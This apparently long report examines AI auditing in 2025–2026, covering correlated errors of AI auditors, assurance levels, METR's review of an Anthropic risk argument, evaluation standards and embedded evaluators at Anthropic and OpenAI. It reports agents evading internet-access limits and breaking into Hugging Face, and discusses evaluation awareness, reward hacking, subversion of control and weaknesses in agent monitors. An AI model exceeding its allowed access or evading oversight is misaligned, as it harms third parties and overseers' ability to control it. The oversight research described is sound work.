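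Sampling would be most useful for checking the tests. If a model gives bad medical advice in 1 of every 1,000 test conversations and 5 of every 1,000 real ones, the tests are misleading and the auditor can look for the reason. A limited release to a few thousand users would allow this comparison before most of the public had access. The auditor would need the company's records for the comparison, which is another form of outside-the-box access.

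### AI systems as auditors

A few hundred human evaluators can't check millions of tests or conversations, so auditors increasingly use AI systems to write tests, grade answers and investigate models. An AI auditor can also read Chiodo's million documents. The main worry is that an AI auditor will miss the same faults as the system it audits, especially if the same company made both.

Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, use a standard formula to show how much this matters. Let the auditee miss a fault with probability *p*_A and the auditor with probability *p*_B. If their misses are independent, both miss it with probability *p*_A × *p*_B. If they tend to miss the same faults, the true probability is higher, and the difference between the two is called the covariance. The correlation, ρ, is the covariance divided by the two standard deviations,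 which for a yes-or-no event are √(*p*(1 − *p*)). Rearranging gives:

P(both miss) = *p*_A*p*_B + ρ√(*p*_A(1 − *p*_A)*p*_B(1 − *p*_B))

If each misses 10 per cent of faults, the first term is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 and the square root is 0.09. With a correlation of 0.5, the probability that both miss a fault is 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.055, or 5.5 per cent, compared with 1 per cent if there is no correlation. The last column of the table shows how this affects the auditor's usefulness.

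| Correlation between misses | Faults that both miss | Share of the auditee's misses that the auditor catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 90% |
| 0.26 | 3.3% | 67% |
| 0.36 | 4.2% | 58% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 45% |
| 1 | 10% | 0% |

Adding more auditors of the same kind doesn't help much. By another standard formula, *n* auditors with a correlation of ρ are equivalent to *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent ones. At a correlation of 0.5, nine auditors are equivalent to 1.8 independent ones, and adding more never raises that above two. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study in which nine AI judges from seven model families cast the equivalent of about two independent votes, which implies a correlation of about 0.44. Those judges were rating text, so the figure may not apply to audits.

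Ghanem and Al-Bander propose grading an audit's independence from 0 to 3 on three scales: who controls the auditor, how much technology it shares with the auditee, and who could have tampered with the evidence. The overall grade is the lowest of the three, so even an auditor appointed by a regulator would get 0 if it used the auditee's own model and relied on the auditee's account of itself. This usefully corrects the usual focus on money. However, the grades depend on judgement, and Ghanem and Al-Bander chose the numbers in their simulations instead of measuring them.

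Using an auditor from a different model family may do little to reduce shared errors. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested this on 15 openly available models, which judged whether statements were true. With one method of reading the models' activations, the correlation between errors was 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them, but the share of false statements that both models accepted was only slightly lower across families (8.9 per cent, compared with 9.8 per cent within them). With another method, that share was slightly higher across families (8.9 per cent, compared with 8.4 per cent).

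The formula helps explain why. In the example above, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the share of faults that both systems miss from 4.2 to 3.3 per cent. Lowering each system's miss rate from 10 to 8 per cent, with the correlation still at 0.36, has almost the same effect. Accuracy can therefore matter as much as family. If the auditee still misses 10 per cent of faults, the auditor from another family loses its advantage once it misses about 15 per cent.

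A smaller study, *Iterative Audit Convergence in LLM-Managed Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), had more encouraging results. It tested whether models from OpenAI, Google and xAI could find defects that researchers had planted in a set of instructions. Each company's model missed different defects, but together they caught all of them. One small set of planted defects is much weaker evidence than 15 models on five datasets, and defects that researchers think of planting may be easier to find than real ones. Still, the study suggests that the benefit of mixing models depends on the task and that auditors should measure it.

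Auditors can detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues gave models pairs of statements such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". If two models both accept both statements, they share an error. The check misses cases where both models accept the false statement and reject the true one, because that looks the same as both being right. Models trained to be consistent will make mostly this kind of error, so passing the check is weak evidence that their answers are correct.

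A simple program with fixed rules can sometimes do better than a second language model. To check whether a purchasing agent paid the same invoice twice, an auditor only needs a program that compares invoices. Ghanem and Al-Bander recommend such checks where possible and want a named person, never an AI system, to issue the audit's conclusion. People also tend to miss the hardest faults, so a human reviewer's misses won't be fully independent of a language model's either.

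The professionals interviewed for *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) wanted to know whether the AI assistant that wrote their tests used current attack techniques, whether it was repeating itself, and how reliably the one that graded the results spotted failures. The study recommends recording which version of each AI assistant and prompt an audit used, and testing them periodically along with the system under audit. An auditor could plant faults, like the hidden behaviours in AuditBench, to estimate the miss rate and the correlation before relying on either.

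## 2025 to 2026: auditing the model or the company, and against what standard

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues argued in *Frontier AI Auditing* that auditors should examine frontier developers as whole organisations, because testing only a chatbot can mislead the public about the company that made it. Even if auditors test the chatbot thoroughly and find it safe, the company's engineers may be using a more capable version that no outsider has seen, or its security may be so weak that a thief could copy the model and run it without safeguards.

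The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the developers' industry body, had described a narrower job for outside assessors the previous August. Its member companies typically assess what a model can do and then whether their safeguards are adequate. Outsiders can confirm or supplement either step "where appropriate".

### Why a test of one model can mislead

Brundage and colleagues use the term *abstraction error* for a wrong conclusion about a company drawn from one part of it. A developer has many models, including research versions, cheaper versions and ones adapted for particular customers. An auditor who tests only the best-known product may miss a riskier one, a mistake they call *portfolio blindness*. The product can also change after the audit even if the model stays the same, because the company loosens a filter or connects the model to a new tool. They call this *configuration drift*, and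 it can make a correct finding out of date within days.

Safe parts can also combine into an unsafe whole. A model may refuse to plan a burglary but answer harmless-looking questions in separate conversations, and those answers may add up to the same plan. Or a company may protect its public service well but leave its stored model weights poorly secured. Thieves have already taken AI research secrets from at least two frontier developers.

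To avoid these errors, Brundage and colleagues want a lead auditor to look together at the models and the software around them, the computing hardware, and how the company makes decisions about safety. Hardware matters because training a large model takes a great deal of computing. If a company's chips ran for a month and its records account for only three weeks, either the records are poor or the company trained something it hasn't disclosed.

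Some evaluators have started to assess more than public products. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally.

Advocates of auditing the whole company are convincing when they warn how little one test can establish, but an auditor who has to cover everything will have to sample more and take more on the company's word. Brundage and colleagues accept that a single audit can have a narrow subject, as long as the auditor explains how that subject relates to the rest of the company.

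### Which risks to cover

Brundage and colleagues want frontier audits to cover at least four categories of risk:

- *Intentional misuse*: people use a model to do harm, for example to commit fraud, carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon.
- *Unintended system behaviour*: a model does something that neither its developer nor its user wanted, such as permanently deleting important files.
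- *Information security*: someone steals model weights or users' data, or tampers with a model.
- *Emergent social phenomena*: people come to harm through their dealings with AI systems, for example through emotional dependence or encouragement to hurt themselves.

In each category, the auditor checks the company's claims and compares its conduct with its own policies, the law and good industry practice. The list leaves out slow changes to society, such as people losing skills because AI does their analysis for them. Brundage and colleagues chose risks that an auditor can link directly to something a company did or failed to do.

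They checked the list against the 300 most recent entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms. The four categories covered every entry except those about non-frontier systems, such as self-driving cars, and those without very significant harm, such as made-up citations in a book.

This check provides little information about discrimination, which is not among their examples. An incident database contains events that somebody noticed and reported. If a hiring tool passes a smaller share of women than men, the disparity may go unreported because no rejected applicant can see the two rates. A harm can also be modest for each person and still affect millions.

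Civil society groups worry about this more generally. CDT warned in September 2026 that a badly designed system of outside assessment could "neglect the AI harms that most impact people", or protect companies more than the public. There are few evaluators, so testing for biological weapons risks leaves them less time to examine software used to decide who gets a job or a loan. A company could also use a good report on catastrophic risk to deflect complaints about bias, which would be a new kind of audit-washing.

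The best reply is that nobody can undo a catastrophe, whereas a court can at least compensate a rejected applicant. Bias also depends heavily on how a customer uses a model, and an auditor at the developer can't foresee every use. Brundage and colleagues describe their audits as one layer, alongside separate assessments for particular industries and uses.

That is a good argument for auditing hiring tools separately, but New York's law showed how easily such audits can fail to happen. Many products also run on the same few models, so one model's bias can spread to many of them. Goyal and colleagues found that deeper access adds little to bias tests, so frontier auditors could include a basic one without giving up much else.

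The law may narrow the scope further. Brundage and colleagues judge that the frontier AI laws in California and New York do not cover emergent social phenomena, while the EU's code of practice partly covers them. An auditor who checked only for compliance with the two American laws could ignore a chatbot that encouraged self-harm.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

Readers of an audit need to know how far the auditor relied on the company's word, so Brundage and colleagues propose four *AI Assurance Levels* (AALs). The higher the level, the more the auditor has checked instead of taking on trust. A higher level doesn't mean that the company is safer, since an auditor could conclude with high assurance that its safeguards are terrible.

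An AAL-1 audit gives *limited* assurance. The auditor spends a few weeks to a few months on one system, sending inputs to several versions of it, reading the model's written reasoning and switching off some filters. The auditor also sees a little confidential information and interviews key staff. The auditor might then report that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that the system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. The auditor takes the company's word for almost everything else, including how it trained the model and whether staff follow its written policies.

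*Moderate* assurance, or AAL-2, takes months and covers the company's practices as well as one or more systems. The auditor gets partial access to the models' internals, samples of training logs, records of computing use and the company's *safety cases*, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe. If the company says it tested a model's hacking ability, the auditor repeats some of the tests. If it says a committee approves each release, the auditor reads the records of a real release and asks staff what happened. The auditor also confirms that customers are getting the audited model. The auditor still has to trust that the samples are typical and that nobody is hiding anything.

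AAL-3, or *high* assurance, is more like permanent supervision. Several organisations audit the company for years, with white-box access to all its models and the authority to examine any decision. They monitor major training runs in real time and account for the company's computing use, so they can tell whether it has secretly carried out a large run. This level assumes that the monitoring works and that at least one of the auditors is honest and competent.

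At AAL-4, *very high* assurance, even someone who expected the company to cheat could rely on the result. Brundage and colleagues have in mind uses such as checking compliance with an AI safety agreement between the US and China. Separate teams would arrive unannounced, take hardware samples apart to look for tampering, and offer rewards to whistleblowers who reveal hidden computing. They would still have to trust that well-studied cryptography has no unknown flaw and that nobody has invented a completely new way to cheat.

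The table gives Brundage and colleagues' estimates from January 2026. They describe the costs as very uncertain.

| Level | Rough cost | When it could be feasible |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already |
| AAL-2 | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026, with work on protecting secrets and agreeing on methods |
| AAL-3 | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027, with large investments soon |
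| AAL-4 | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027, with large investments soon |

The paper recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI, and AAL-2 as the near-term goal for the companies closest to the state of the art. These could be, for example, companies that in the past year had a system within three months of the best. Some of the paper's co-authors work for METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that would get more work if companies followed this advice. But the paper openly acknowledges that an AAL-1 audit shows little, and that some professions would not call it an audit.

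My main doubt about the scale, which would be hard to resolve, is that it combines time, access, breadth and scepticism in one number, even though an audit can be strong on some of these and weak on others.

### METR's review of an Anthropic argument

METR's review of part of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report was an audit of this mixed kind. In that part, Anthropic argued that there was a very low risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. AI systems that could do research without people might speed up progress in dangerous fields, including AI itself. METR drew on tests it had already done, but its main task was to judge whether Anthropic's evidence supported the conclusion.

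That evidence was mostly a survey of 16 Anthropic staff, because Opus 4.6 did too well on most of the company's autonomy tests for them to be informative. The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it.

According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic gave a small METR team a confidential supplement containing its internal review of the report, some results from its monitoring for signs of faster AI research, and the survey questions with details of how it had followed up on the answers. METR and Anthropic discussed this material in a shared Slack channel. The team could also draw on what it had learned in March, when METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted version of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by the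 same model.

METR concluded that the survey could not support such a confident claim. The lowest answer staff could choose was "unlikely", meaning a chance below 50 per cent. All 16 would have given the same answers whether they all thought the chance was 40 per cent or one in a million.

Five of the 16 initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. Because Anthropic singled out the answers that implied more risk, it was much more likely to catch mistakes in that direction. METR saw no sign that anyone had put strong pressure on the five, but it received only summaries of the conversations. It also thought the survey's wording might have encouraged low answers, because the key question was in a table about abilities that "we don't expect to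 see".

The reasoning also had gaps. Anthropic treated AI research as an early warning for automation in other fields, such as weapons research, without explicitly arguing for this. It also assumed that the risk was low if AI could not do the whole job. METR pointed out that if AI systems ran all the experiments and people only chose the direction, AI progress could still accelerate dramatically.

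METR (2026) still agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. Its own tests supported this conclusion, and after months of public use there were no credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field of research. METR would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the evidence in Anthropic's report. A simple pass or fail could not express that METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion but found the argument for it inadequate.

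METR published two versions of the review on 8 May 2026. The original covered the report as it stood on 27 April. The updated version assumed that Anthropic would make certain corrections, which removed two of METR's complaints:

1. Anthropic had written that none of the participants believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold. In fact, one of the five whom it contacted had never directly answered the question. METR had called this a significant issue.
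2. Anthropic had left out the word "modest" when it described the software improvements in the question. METR had called this a minor issue.

All the other criticisms stayed. The miscount involved only one person, but METR could not have found it without Anthropic's confidential account of the survey. METR was right to publish both versions and recommend the original, because the updated one on its own credited Anthropic with corrections it had not yet made.

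This review does not fit neatly on the AAL scale. METR saw the kind of confidential documents an AAL-2 auditor would want, but took important summaries on trust, as an AAL-1 auditor would. Anthropic could also have vetoed publication, though it allowed the review to appear without redactions.

Auditors who review a company's argument also start from the subject the company chose. Neither Anthropic's report nor METR's review applied to Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that Anthropic already had when the review came out. METR said so in a footnote, but a reader who took the review as a judgement on Anthropic as a whole would have read it too broadly. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi (2026) found a similar gap in the August edition of Anthropic's report, which left cyberattacks out of its core threats. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, can request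 an outside review of the report but had not done so.

### Defined criteria or freedom to investigate

METR chose which of Anthropic's claims to assess and how serious each fault was. Accounting and certification firms dislike this kind of work because another evaluator might have made different choices. Desai wants assessors to use defined criteria, explain their methods, submit to independent quality review and, where appropriate, be accredited. On 29 September 2026, AI companies agreed to a White House accord that calls for outside auditors or evaluators but does not define who qualifies. Desai points out that two companies could keep this promise with assessments of very different quality.

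The case for fixed criteria is practical. A bank choosing between two AI suppliers needs reports it can compare, and a court can hardly decide whether an auditor was negligent if nobody had defined the job. BABL AI's *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance* argues that an international standard, ISAE 3000, already gives auditors a structure. The standard distinguishes five roles: the organisation responsible for the subject of the audit, whoever measures that subject, whoever commissions the audit, the auditor and the intended readers. Listing the roles makes it easier to notice when one organisation fills more than one. Anthropic, for example, was responsible for its model and also ran the survey that measured the risk.

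But a checklist could easily have missed METR's best finding. If a criterion had required Anthropic to consult qualified staff before ruling out a danger, Anthropic would have met it with a survey whose answers could not distinguish a 40 per cent chance from almost none. To notice that flaw, someone had to read the questions and think about what the answers could mean. Companies can also prepare for fixed tests, and frontier models change faster than committees can rewrite criteria. These are the best reasons to let technical evaluators investigate whatever they find.

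Critics of that freedom reasonably reply that an evaluator might concentrate on a favourite risk or present a hunch as a finding, and that most readers lack the expertise to notice. If the company disputes the result, the evaluator has no agreed procedure to point to.

Brundage and colleagues propose a compromise in which audits follow a common process and report format, but auditors can choose their measures and widen the scope when a problem appears. The company could correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions. This seems better than either approach alone, though it needs people skilled in both technical evaluation and assurance. Desai acknowledges that neither technical evaluators nor assurance professionals are automatically qualified to assess every part of an AI system. The NAAIMES (2026) network of state AI institutes is working on internationally recognised ways to measure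 advanced AI, which could gradually let auditors standardise more of each audit.

### AEF-1: conditions for the evaluator

The AEF-1 standard sets minimum conditions for an outside evaluation and leaves the choice of tests to the evaluator, while the AIUC-1 standard sets requirements for a product.

The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators, published the AEF-1 standard in 2025. According to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), the Forum's founding members include METR, Transluce, SecureBio, RAND and the institute that Miles Brundage runs, and the European AI Office has endorsed key provisions of AEF-1.

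*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* summarises the conditions for independent evaluation. Evaluators must at least be able to send a system any queries they like, and ideally have access to its internals. They also need enough computing power to explore and repeat tests, enough time, and control over the scope, the methods and the presentation of results. The company being evaluated must not control the evaluator organisationally or financially, and the evaluator must disclose potential conflicts of interest.

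The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) lists Transluce, METR and SecureBio as early adopters. All three are founding members of the forum, so their adoption doesn't show that other evaluators accept the standard.

*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that the rules on conflicts of interest are full of loopholes. One checklist question covers evaluation staff who simultaneously work for the company or a direct competitor, but not people who left the company last month or have a job offer from it. The scientific journal PNAS considers competing interests from the previous 48 months. When METR assessed Anthropic in November 2026, one evaluator was discussing a job with Anthropic, yet METR could correctly answer "No" to the question about simultaneous employment. Bak-Coleman learned of the talks from METR's own disclosures,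 but a less candid evaluator could have left them out and still answered the question truthfully.

AEF-1 also bans only the company under evaluation from controlling the evaluator. A rival could control the evaluator without breaking that rule, although the evaluator would have to disclose any shares the rival held. Bak-Coleman gives the example of Goodfire. Anthropic invested in it in 2025, and OpenAI chose it as an assessor in November 2026. The public announcements don't show that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. The Forum should close both loopholes, which would take only a few sentences.

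A harder problem is that AEF-1 applies to evaluators who already have access and doesn't give others the means to conduct an evaluation. In 2025, Kenyan researchers wrote tasks about fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili for a joint test of AI agents by several countries' AI institutes, but there is no record of Kenya running the models. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* examined 12 African evaluation projects and found that evaluators who designed their own tests, but did not control the computing, funding or model access behind them, had at most partial independence.

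### AIUC-1 and SOC 2: requirements for the product

AIUC-1 is a standard for AI agents sold to businesses. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, it covers areas such as security, safety, reliability, data privacy and accountability. Fieldguide (2026), a company that sells AI software to auditors, announced in May that its agents had passed. For certification, testers run an agent through thousands of adversarial scenarios based on real incidents, and they retest it at least every three months.

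Businesses can combine AIUC-1 with a *SOC 2* examination, in which an accounting firm checks a company's controls over areas such as security and confidentiality. For example, the firm might check whether the company closes the accounts of staff who leave. AIUC-1 is meant to cover the particular ways an AI agent can fail, which SOC 2 doesn't cover. Desai reports that the AICPA, the American accountants' professional body, now offers the two together, working with the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which created AIUC-1.

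| | AEF-1 | AIUC-1 with SOC 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Subject of the rules | The evaluator's access, resources and independence | The AI agent and the controls of the company selling it |
| Choice of tests | The evaluator decides | The standards largely determine it |
| What readers get | The evaluator's findings and a checklist of conditions | A certificate and an accountant's report |

A certificate is convenient for a buyer, and testing every three months will catch some configuration drift. But a company can change its agent's instructions the day after a test. Test scenarios based on past incidents may not cover new kinds of attack, and even thousands of passed tests can't rule out a rare failure.

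AIUC also maintains the standard, accredits the auditors who apply it and sells insurance for AI agents, roles that are kept separate under other standards. It should want accurate tests because it sells insurance, but it also sells certificates and so benefits when more companies pass. Schellman says people from Anthropic founded AIUC. Schellman is an accredited AIUC-1 auditor and Desai runs it, so her praise for the joint offering deserves some caution.

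For now the two standards mostly apply to different things. Fixed tests suit an agent that a business buys to do a few known tasks, such as checking invoices. The agent often runs on a frontier developer's model, which can do far more than anyone could list in advance, so the model's auditor needs much more freedom to investigate. Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit of the agent is fully credible only if somebody has also audited the model.

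## July to December 2026: evaluators working inside AI companies

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally got around limits on their internet access and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Tests of OpenAI's products could hardly have given a warning, because about 95 per cent of the agents ran on an unreleased model. OpenAI let three outsiders into its offices to investigate. By December, several teams of evaluators were working inside Anthropic and OpenAI, or about to start. Auditors disagreed about whether these evaluators could see enough, and whether they would stay critical of people they met every day.

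### Six days at OpenAI

The three outsiders were Ajeya Cotra and Hjalmar Wijk of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety group Redwood Research. They worked at OpenAI for six days, and their findings appeared on 26 August in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, they could not query the main model involved or directly access the relevant data about OpenAI's infrastructure.

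*The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) lists further limits. OpenAI let the team examine only the period from 26 June to 13 July, although the activity had begun weeks earlier and continued afterwards. The team also got much of the data late. Greenblatt wrote that their understanding of events "shifted greatly" during their last visit, when they obtained a much more complete dataset. Without that visit, they might have published a different account.

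They also had more transcripts than they could read. Three people working eight hours a day for six days have 144 hours, but reading 1,000 transcripts at half an hour each would take 500, and the team had well over 1,000, many of them long. They therefore gave much of the reading to AI agents, including OpenAI's model Sol, which had taken part in the activity under investigation. Greenblatt half-jokingly called the result a "slop-vestigation", after the slang for careless AI output. A model is a poor investigator of its own conduct because it may overlook the same things again. Rereading a random sample by hand, or with another developer's model, would at least have shown how much Sol missed.

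Even so, the investigation told the public things that no outside test could have revealed. One OpenAI team had noticed an agent with forbidden internet access in late May. Another found related evidence on 27 June, after an automated alarm. The break-in happened on 11 July, and OpenAI took another week to understand it.

Jackson and Ford gave OpenAI credit for inviting anyone at all, but objected that the company "got to decide who the investigators were and what they saw". There may have been good reasons for some of the limits, such as the short time available. But OpenAI had an interest in what the investigators reported, and an investigator who can't examine events before 26 June can't fully explain why nobody acted in May. Cotra herself said that the public shouldn't have to rely on companies to bring in investigators voluntarily.

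### The September pledges

On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay urging AI companies to increase their models' capabilities more slowly. A company could easily claim to have slowed down when it hadn't, so Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside the companies to check. Krywko reports that evaluators at Anthropic would get access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams, and the right to publish their findings. Amodei committed Anthropic to such an ongoing arrangement whatever its competitors did.

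Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged on the same day to give independent evaluators "employee-like access". Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft signalled general support for the idea.

"Employee-like" access is a vague standard, because a recruiter and a senior researcher at the same company may have completely different permissions. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* proposes that evaluators see what the company's own staff see when doing similar risk assessments, or what its senior alignment researchers see. It also recommends giving evaluators anything else they ask for, unless the company has a specific reason to refuse and explains it to them.

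In his pledge, Amodei had already made a similar comparison, with Anthropic's own risk teams. But a week later, Anthropic acknowledged that no standards existed for what embedded evaluators should be able to see or how they should report it. It nevertheless described a fairly demanding plan of its own, in which evaluators would observe models during training, follow decisions about those models and speak directly to employees.

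### What an evaluator can learn inside

Until recently, most outside evaluators tested a model's final *checkpoint*, the saved copy that the company was about to release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why testing at this stage comes too late or reveals too little.

A model can do harm while only the company is using it. It might tamper with the training of its successor months before anyone outside the company knows about either model. Many risks also depend as much on the company's procedures as on the model, for example on whether its monitors cover every agent and how staff respond to alarms. A model may also recognise a test and behave differently, a problem known as evaluation awareness.

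Some direct evidence supports the point about procedures. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* describes this as the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems. The employee found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. A customer with black-box access could not have found them, because customers never encounter those monitors. The trial was small, but it revealed faults that Anthropic could then fix.

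Embedding may also help with evaluation awareness. Chiodo wanted auditors to sample what models do when they don't suspect a test, and Steinhardt objected that this can't reveal problems before they happen. A frontier developer's own staff use a new model for real work well before its release, so an evaluator inside the company could sample records of that work before the public has access. But engineers use a model differently from the public, so the sample would not represent use after release.

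Working on site can also make deep access safer, because the company can keep confidential information on its premises. An evaluator who sees a surprising result can ask the person who ran the experiment about it the same day.

The Hugging Face break-in is weaker evidence for embedding than Apollo implies. Tests of a finished model would indeed have come too late. But OpenAI's employees already had employee-level access and missed the problem for weeks, so an embedded evaluator might have missed it too. The best argument for an outsider is that someone with no product to ship, and with a right to see unresolved security alarms, could have asked in June what had happened to the May warning. That would take an evaluator who was already there, with broad enough access to know that the warning existed, and not one who spent six days in the building after the event.

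Apollo's title is also an overstatement. Gender Shades and the Transluce study of user awareness were meaningful external tests, and neither required evaluators to work inside a company. Embedding is necessary for studying training and internal use, but it does little to show how a released product treats its users.

### Friends, job offers and bank examiners

Chiodo expects auditors who work inside a company to find it hard to criticise the company. He told Krywko that they get a badge and a desk, they enjoy the Friday drinks, and the staff become "almost your friends". Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law, innovation and society at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

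*Cultural capture* can happen without a bribe or conscious favour. Suppose an evaluator finds that a company's monitor overlooks one kind of agent. The engineer responsible, who has had lunch with the evaluator every day for two months, explains that a repair is planned and that the gap has caused no trouble so far. The evaluator sincerely concludes that the gap is minor, though an outsider with the same facts might call it serious.

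But Chiodo also thinks auditors need access to people above all. A rule keeping evaluators away from staff would protect their judgement but take away their best source. Evaluators and staff will therefore have some contact, and other industries have also had to decide how to manage it. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* mentions nuclear power, food production and banking as fields with on-site assessment.

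Banking is the closest comparison, because US government examiners have long had offices inside the largest banks. Their record gives Edwards's warning some support. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York had Columbia University professor David Beim review its supervision of banks. Beim's report described examiners who deferred too much to the banks and staff who hesitated to disagree. The report covered one institution, relied largely on interviews, and can't separate the effect of working inside a bank from the effect of Fed managers discouraging dissent.

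A bank examiner is also better protected than an AI evaluator. The law entitles the examiner to see the bank's records, and the bank can't end the examination because it dislikes the line of questioning. Evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI work there by invitation. Like examiners, they work alongside friendly colleagues, but the companies can also decline to invite them back. If examiners with legal powers became deferential, evaluators without any should expect at least as much pressure to defer.

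The prospect of a job is another route to capture. METR disclosed that one of its evaluators was discussing a job at Anthropic when METR assessed the company in the autumn. Embedding will probably make this more common, since the company's managers can watch a talented evaluator at work for months. The protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, which deal with job offers reasonably well but don't address the influence of socializing with company staff, such as over lunch.

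It is also hard to decide how long evaluators should stay. Auditors of suppliers were more lenient with suppliers they had inspected before, which suggests that stays should be short. But short stays limited the Hugging Face investigation, and *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends that assessments run continuously because the models and safeguards keep changing. An evaluation organisation could stay in a company permanently while rotating the people who work there. It could also have colleagues who have never met the company's staff decide how serious each finding is.

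Nobody has yet measured whether, or how quickly, evaluators inside an AI company change their outlook. The evaluation organisation could easily start by giving the same evidence to its embedded team and to a second team kept away from the company's staff, then comparing their ratings over a year. If the embedded team became steadily more forgiving than the other, that would be a fair sign of capture. It might also mean that the embedded team understood the context better, so someone would have to look at the cases where the two disagreed.

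### The terms of each arrangement

On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had begun work with "employee-like access". The team has six members, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). OpenAI announced its four evaluators on 16 November. The table compares the terms. METR's policy of taking no money from frontier developers applies to both of its rows.

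| Evaluator | Staff | Duration | Systems | Contact with employees | Who sets the questions | Payment and resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people | From October; Amodei pledged an ongoing arrangement | Internal tools and extensive non-public data | Direct, on Anthropic's description of embedding | METR, in its own risk assessments | No fee; Anthropic supplies equipment and workspace |
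| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people | Four months | Selected models and checkpoints, training records, monitoring systems | Pre-approved staff; others only after Apollo involves OpenAI | Apollo's four claims, within a scope set with OpenAI | OpenAI supplies tools and computing |
| METR at OpenAI | A METR team | First phase, with two assessments planned | Samples from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; monitors later | Responsible researchers, as the work requires | METR, within the chosen run and agreed access | No fee |
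| Transluce at OpenAI | People whom OpenAI has approved | Six weeks from early December | A handful of models, selected internal tests, transcripts, safety cases | Responsible researchers, as the work requires | Transluce, on OpenAI's own alignment tests | No fee; OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Interpretability researchers | First phase | The internals of models in training | OpenAI's researchers are the main audience | Agreed aims: monitoring, debugging and alignment | Goodfire uses its own analysis platform |

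*Reinforcement learning*, in METR's row, trains a model by having it try a task many times and strengthening whatever behavior scored well. Evaluators care about it because a model can learn to get the reward by cheating, and may then cheat elsewhere.

On paper, the evaluators had a good deal of say over the questions. OpenAI did set out what it wanted outsiders to examine. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that in September it published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors. But the four claims in Apollo's pilot closely follow a list that Apollo had drawn up itself, in *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026). They concern *subversion*, meaning attempts by a model to undermine the methods its developer uses to align or control it:

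1. Training did not reward subversion.
2. Demanding tests do not bring it out.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. If a model reasoned about subversion, OpenAI would be able to detect it.

These are good claims to audit because evidence could disprove each one. One clear case in OpenAI's logs would refute the third. Confirming them is much harder and requires records from many models and many kinds of use.

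A say over the questions is worth little without the records needed to answer them, and OpenAI controls access to those records. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states openly that its staff can ask for more access during the pilot, but "OpenAI decides whether we get it". Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused. It can also take a dispute to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. These measures put some pressure on OpenAI to have a reason for each refusal, but they are weaker than a rule that grants access by default, because an appeal could easily take up most of the time left in a six-week pilot.

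OpenAI also approves each Transluce employee who takes part, and can screen them for conflicts of interest and for security or confidentiality problems. Those are sensible grounds for keeping someone away from unreleased models, but a company could also use them to exclude a known critic. Evaluators should therefore report when a company rejects their staff, as well as when it refuses to give them data.

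### Goodfire's two jobs

Goodfire does *interpretability*, the study of what happens inside a model as it processes an input. Goodfire's researchers will use its platform to help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs. OpenAI says this work is mainly for its own researchers, who will use it to make safety improvements (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). Goodfire will also publish some findings.

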